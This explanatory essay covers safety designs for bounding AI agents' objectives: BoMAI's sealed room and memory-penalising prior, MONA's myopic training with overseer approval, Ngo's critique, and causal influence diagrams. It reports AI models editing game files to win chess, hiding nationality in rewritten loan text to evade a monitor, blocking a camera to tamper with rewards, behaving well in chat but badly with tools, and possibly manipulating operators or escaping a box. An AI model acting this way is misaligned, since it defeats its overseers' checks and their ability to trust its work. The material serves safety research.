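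Studies that trained models to cheat, rather than to play well, don't test the prediction that learning chess would give a language model no wider desire to win. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model on the same game, one that can win only through legal play and another that can also win by editing the game's files, which some models did in the Palisade chess study. If only the second copy behaves differently on unrelated tasks after training, the cheating is responsible, but if both do, training to win may be enough to cause the change.

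An assessor of the language-model Go agent should test it with its shell and files available, because a model can give good answers about shutdown in a chat and act differently when it can run commands. After Anthropic gave its cheating model standard safety training based on conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when using tools.

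## How to build an agent whose objective stays within set limits

Designers can keep an agent's goals narrow by limiting which rewards its objective counts and what its actions can affect before those rewards arrive. They can't do it by limiting what the agent knows if it has to answer questions about medicine or engineering, because those answers require it to represent the wider world. In BoMAI, a theoretical design, a universal learner runs in a sealed room, and its objective counts rewards only until the door opens. MONA, which works with real language models, trains an agent one step at a time and leaves long-term judgement to an overseer.

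### One episode in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe BoMAI, which stands for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It is a relative of AIXI, and no real computer could run it either. At each step it prints text on a screen. A human operator in the same room reads the text, then types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has m steps, numbered from 0, and at step j BoMAI maximises

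E[rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + rₘ₋₁]

which is the expected sum of the rewards left in that episode. Rewards from later episodes don't appear in it.

The room has one door, and no information can leave while it is closed. If the operator presses the button to open it, then before the door opens, the computer enters a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The door locks again when an operator returns and starts the next episode.

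Suppose BoMAI could persuade the operator to go out and build a machine that would give it the maximum reward forever. Events would have to happen in this order:

1. BoMAI prints the message.
2. The operator presses the button, and all remaining rewards in the episode become 0.
3. The door opens and the operator builds the machine.
4. The machine raises rewards in later episodes.

All the rewards in BoMAI's objective are fixed before the operator leaves. If the message appears with 40 steps to go, and BoMAI would otherwise have earned 0.8 per step, the plan loses 32 units of reward and gains nothing. The argument depends on the order of events, not their speed, so an episode could last a week as long as the room stayed sealed throughout.

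Sealing the room is an engineering problem, and Cohen and colleagues sketch a solution. They put a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers. A Faraday cage around the outermost box blocks radio signals. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. They think a nation or a large company could afford to build it.

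### Exploration through a human mentor

BoMAI has to explore in order to learn, but an agent that chose its own experiments might eventually try something catastrophic just to find out whether it earned reward. BoMAI therefore leaves exploration to a human mentor, who is a different person from the operator and chooses every action in an exploratory episode. The probability that an episode is exploratory is

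p = min(1, η × IG)

where IG is how much BoMAI expects to learn, about both its environment and the mentor's policy, if the mentor takes over. The constant η sets how readily it asks.

Exploration becomes rare because BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. Exploring with probability p brings an expected information gain of at least p × IG, which equals p²/η when p is below 1. The total gain can't exceed the initial uncertainty, so the sum of p² over all episodes must be finite. A constant p of 0.1 would break this limit, since every 100 episodes would add 1 to the sum. But p could fall as 1/i, where i is the episode number, and exploratory episodes would then become rarer without ever stopping. Cohen and colleagues suggest dismissing the mentor once BoMAI performs well enough, though this would remove any guarantee that it will keep improving.

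BoMAI has also been proven to eventually earn at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the hypotheses BoMAI considers. This assumption makes the design impossible to run, because one of those hypotheses has to simulate the entire world.

### A prior that penalises memory

The sealed room makes outside plans useless, but BoMAI acts on what its model predicts, and the model could wrongly predict that such plans would increase its reward. In one possible model, the reward is the number the operator enters, while in another it is the number stored on the computer, which someone could alter after the episode. As with the distal and proximal models of reward, both fit the data equally well if nobody has tampered with the memory. Under the stored-number model, BoMAI might try to trick the operator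 into starting a process outside the room that later changes the stored reward.

The remedy is a prior, or set of initial weights for the hypotheses, that penalises memory use during episodes. Each hypothesis can use only ℓ cells of working memory while it predicts the events of an episode, but as many as it needs between episodes. Its initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1.

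A hypothesis in which today's reward depends on later outside events has to simulate those events before outputting the reward, so it needs extra memory cells during the episode. If the reward is instead whatever the operator enters, the hypothesis can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends. If β is 0.5 and the outside events take up 100 extra cells, the penalty divides the first hypothesis's initial weight by about 10³⁰. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) also penalizes the number of internal states in the program, since a program could otherwise use its states as extra memory.

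The safety theorem concerns "benign" models, in which the rewards of an episode do not depend on outside events caused by actions in that episode. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1. The proof works like this:

1. BoMAI's most probable model eventually predicts the results of its own behaviour almost perfectly.
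2. If β is small enough, that model very probably ends up using no more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model would need.
3. By assumption, any model that is this accurate without being benign needs more memory than that.
4. The most probable model must therefore be benign.

The third line is the Space Requirements Assumption. Cohen and colleagues tested a looser version of it, that a larger environment takes more memory to model. For each of ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard, OpenAI Gym, they found the smallest neural network among the agents with above-median scores. They used the width of the network's largest hidden layer as a proxy for memory, and the number of variables in the task as a proxy for the environment's size. The widths ranged from 8 to 24 for tasks with two to four variables, and were 400 and 1,600 for the two tasks with 24 variables.

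This result only weakly supports the assumption, because the programmers who chose those widths may not have tried to make them small. The two largest tasks have the same number of variables, but one network is four times as wide as the other, so difficulty seems to matter as well as size. The networks also had to perform the tasks, which is different from modelling them. Cohen and colleagues present the result only as a sign that researchers can test the assumption, and propose comparing two environments, one of which contains the other.

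A severe penalty also slows learning. Suppose an accurate model needs 1,000 more cells than a crude one. At β = 0.5, the evidence must favour the accurate model by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ before BoMAI adopts it. If each episode favours it by a factor of two, this takes 1,000 episodes, compared with 2,000 at β = 0.25.

### Objections to BoMAI

Cohen's 2019 forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* offered prizes for criticism of an early version. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that BoMAI would produce answers that look good to a human but may not be good. Another participant, Wei Dai, gave the example of an operator who describes symptoms and asks whether to seek emergency treatment. If BoMAI says yes, the operator leaves and the remaining rewards are lost, so it has an incentive to say no even if the operator is seriously ill. This incentive would be weaker if the operator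 could enter a single reward for the whole episode at any point.

Cohen replied that people can survive bad answers and learn from them. A cancer researcher could test one of BoMAI's proposals, find that it fails, and return better able to judge the next one. The 2021 paper adds two variants that aim for correct answers. In one, two agents in the same room argue for opposite answers, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the operator reads the agent's text and then states a probability that an event will happen. The agent's score is the logarithm of that probability if the event happens, and the logarithm of one minus that probability if it doesn't. If the event happens, moving the operator from 50% to 90% raises the score from −0.69 to −0.11. By design, this agent's model treats the record of events as independent of its actions, so the agent has no incentive to make a prediction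 come true.

Dai's more serious worry was that BoMAI might earn high rewards by persuading the operator of a world view that calls for being generous to it, and that the operator might then spread those ideas outside. This would affect people even though BoMAI had not aimed at it. Cohen thought that an accidental catastrophe was unlikely without any optimisation towards one, and that developers could change the set-up whenever an operator was manipulated. Dai answered that each new attempt could also produce a catastrophic form of manipulation. If each attempt carried a 1% risk, 50 attempts would carry a risk of about 39%. Dai's argument is stronger, because the theorem limits only the outside effects that BoMAI has an incentive to cause, which leaves accidental ones possible.

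The largest prize, $120, went to Dai for objecting that the shortest program that predicts the operator well might simulate a world in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings could predict accurately for as long as this gained them influence over BoMAI, then change their predictions to serve their own ends. Cohen argued that a program that simply predicts should run faster than one that first simulates beings who decide to predict. Dai and Christiano replied that the simulation might still be favored because its program could be shorter, with the beings working out complicated shortcuts themselves. Cohen put the chance of such models dominating that version at perhaps one in five, and later replaced the prior. The published prior doesn't penalize computation between episodes, when the beings could do most of their thinking, so it doesn't clearly remove the problem. The theorem rules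 out such models only if the Space Requirements Assumption rules them out.

Another commenter would not trust any box to hold a superintelligent system, which might understand physics that its builders did not. They also pointed out that making the operator harder to manipulate makes breaking out of the box more attractive. Cohen agreed that the design is unsafe if the box leaks.

The theorem also guarantees only that BoMAI *eventually* uses benign models, so a disaster could come first. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI would learn very early that rewards stop when the door opens, long before it knew enough about the outside world to plan anything there. This is plausible, especially if the mentor opens the door early in a few exploratory episodes, but it is not part of the proof.

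Some failures would be visible. If a change outside the room alters rewards during an episode, the room is not fully isolated. If BoMAI repeatedly gives up reward in one episode and earns more in the next, its behaviour is not confined to one episode. If answers that earned full marks keep turning out to be wrong, BoMAI has learned to persuade the operator.

### Why isolation and a short episode need each other

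| | Outside effects can return during the episode | Room sealed until the episode ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective counts one episode** | Fast outside effects are in scope | Outside effects are out of scope |
| **Objective counts later episodes** | Fast and slow outside effects are in scope | Slow outside effects are in scope |

A short episode doesn't keep an agent's objective within set limits unless the agent is also isolated from the outside world. The trading program with an effective horizon of ten seconds could still profit from moving prices on another continent, because the benefit arrived within those ten seconds.

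An agent's isolation has to last for as long as its objective counts rewards. Suppose that an agent works in a sealed room, but its objective counts rewards for the next year. Even if the room works perfectly all Monday, the agent could give up 5 units of reward that day to persuade the operator to change the reward program overnight, and then gain 50 units from Tuesday onwards.

The Go program needs no special design, because its return stops at the end of the game and its search simulates only the game. Designers of the language-model Go agent would have to cut off its network access, run the rule checker on a separate machine and restore every file after each game. They would also have to credit each move only with the current game's result. Keeping the best of many agents could undo this by creating a hidden incentive that spans episodes.

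### MONA and the overseer's foresight

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, shortens the objective further, to a single step. An action's score is

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn plans with many steps, but only through steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

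*MONA* tests a method aimed at multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns undeserved reward through several steps, at least two of which are useless without each other. The paper compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two with language models, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the first step got credit for the second step's reward.

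In the programming environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a problem and then code to pass them. Another model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended on how many of the tests it passed. Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both score 1, but the code scores 1 on the easy tests and only 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores when it rewards the choice of tests, so it favours easy tests, with a total of 2 against 1.6. MONA counts only the tests' own score, which is 1 in both cases, so it favours neither. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more measured reward, but MONA's code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers first told it to write incorrect solutions, and they think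 this affected how it learned.

The loan environment tested whether a model would pass hidden information to itself. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched it 70% of the time. In five runs, the model under ordinary training exceeded the best score possible without nationality, although a second model that penalised any mention of nationality found almost none. The rewritten text conveyed nationality through its tone. In one case, the model described an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures.

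When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's stayed about the same. This is good causal evidence that only the ordinary agent was using nationality. It is less clear that the penalty taught the model to hide that use. In one experiment, the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality and the model still hid its use of it, so it was probably reluctant to mention nationality before training began.

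The third environment is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block its view with one box and then push in both. This gives a higher total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that optimised over a long horizon learned to block the camera, while those that optimised one step at a time did not. With noise added to the approval, agents needed a somewhat longer horizon to finish the task, but even with a lot of noise, they performed well without tampering at some horizons. The approval scores came from a policy that already behaved well, so this experiment assumes an overseer who knows what good behaviour looks like.

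MONA stops working if the approval depends on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen model made the decision from the agent's text, and the result became the agent's approval score. The agent learned to slant its text so that the frozen model would infer the nationality. One warning sign is therefore that overseers wait to see whether a plan works before scoring its first step. Another is a measured score that rises while results on independent tests get worse.

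MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. If a single step can be a shell command that changes the reward within that step, the agent's objective still includes that outside effect, so MONA needs isolation too.

MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate. In 2016, AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have rated that move poorly. Using MONA to train a Go program would weaken its play and add little safety, because its scoring rule is exact. The method makes more sense when designers trust neither the outcome score nor their ability to detect cheating. In January 2025,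 *MONA* advised against using the method on the systems of the time and recommended studying it for much more capable ones.

### The case against myopic training

In his 2020 essay *Arguments Against Myopic Training*, Richard Ngo questioned the value of training an agent to maximise an overseer's approval one step at a time. If that approval were perfect, it would equal Q\*(s, a), the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that maximises Q\* at each step behaves exactly like one that maximises the whole sum of rewards. To predict its score, the agent has to work out the long-term consequences of its actions, so one-step training can produce an agent that thinks many steps ahead.

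The equivalence holds in the other direction too. For any approval function A and a discount factor γ below 1, define the reward as

R(s, a) = A(s, a) − γ E[maxₐ′ A(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available there. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of R ranks its actions exactly as A does. Ngo concluded that myopic training has no major benefit to justify the extra work for overseers, who must judge the first step of a long plan instead of scoring its result.

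Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, agreed that myopic training need not lead to myopic thinking, but replied that it makes scoring mistakes less damaging. Suppose an agent could spend ten steps preparing to tamper with its reward and then collect 1 undeserved unit per step for 1,000 steps. Without discounting, ordinary training credits the first preparatory step with nearly 1,000 units. Under myopic training, each of the ten steps earns only the overseer's rating of that step, so the overseer would have to make ten separate mistakes to reward all the preparation.

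The formula for R doesn't undermine this reply, because R matches the approval function only by subtracting the value of the future approval that an action makes possible. An ordinary reward, such as 1 for every box in the hole, includes no such subtraction. The results in *MONA* support Shah here, since the same rewards led to cheating under one method but not the other.

Ngo's point about thinking still stands. *MONA* accepts that a model with a lasting character might pursue long-term schemes that its training never rewarded. Myopic training removes a reason for a model to develop long-term goals, but it doesn't remove goals that came from elsewhere. Language models bring habits and knowledge from pretraining, and where two actions earn the same score, as with the easy and thorough tests, myopic training doesn't directly push the model to change those habits.

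### Checking a design with a causal diagram

Before building an agent, designers can look for unwanted incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, a method Tom Everitt and colleagues introduced in 2019. The diagram has a node for the agent's decision, for each thing the decision might affect, and for each reward in the objective. An arrow means one node directly influences another. For a single decision, the agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to one of these rewards.

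For the Go program, the recorded reward is the number in memory that training uses:

move → board → result of the game → recorded reward

If the objective counts the recorded reward, the path reaches it, so there is an incentive to influence it. The only route runs through the result of the game, however, so the only way to influence it is to win. A memory fault could also change the record, which adds an arrow from "memory fault" to "recorded reward". No arrow leads from the move to the fault, so there is no incentive to cause one. If an assessor discovered a legal position that made the recording program crash and store a win, the diagram would need another path:

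move → crash → recorded reward

There would then be an incentive to cause the crash.

The program's search needs a separate diagram, because it counts the results of simulated games:

candidate move → simulated board → simulated result

The recorded reward isn't on this path, so the search doesn't select moves for their effect on it, even if real moves can change it. Training could still reinforce a move that happened to change the record.

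In BoMAI's diagram, arrows lead from the agent's text to the operator, from the operator to the outside world, and from there to the rewards of later episodes. No arrow leads from the outside world back to the current episode's rewards. A leak in the room would add that arrow, and an objective that counted later episodes would give the agent an incentive to use the existing path. *MONA* uses the same method to prove that its agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but does have an incentive to control the current approval.

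Leaving an arrow out of the diagram assumes that one variable does not directly affect another. That assumption can be wrong if there is a channel nobody thought of, such as the circuit-board tracks that picked up radio signals in Layzell's experiment, so the assessor still has to test for such channels on the real machine.

Cohen and colleagues warn that an agent may behave unsafely even if its causal diagram looks safe. BoMAI needed its memory penalty because its model could contain a causal link that didn't exist in the real room. A trained network may also learn a goal that differs from the objective in the diagram, so a diagram can't replace tests of the agent's behaviour.
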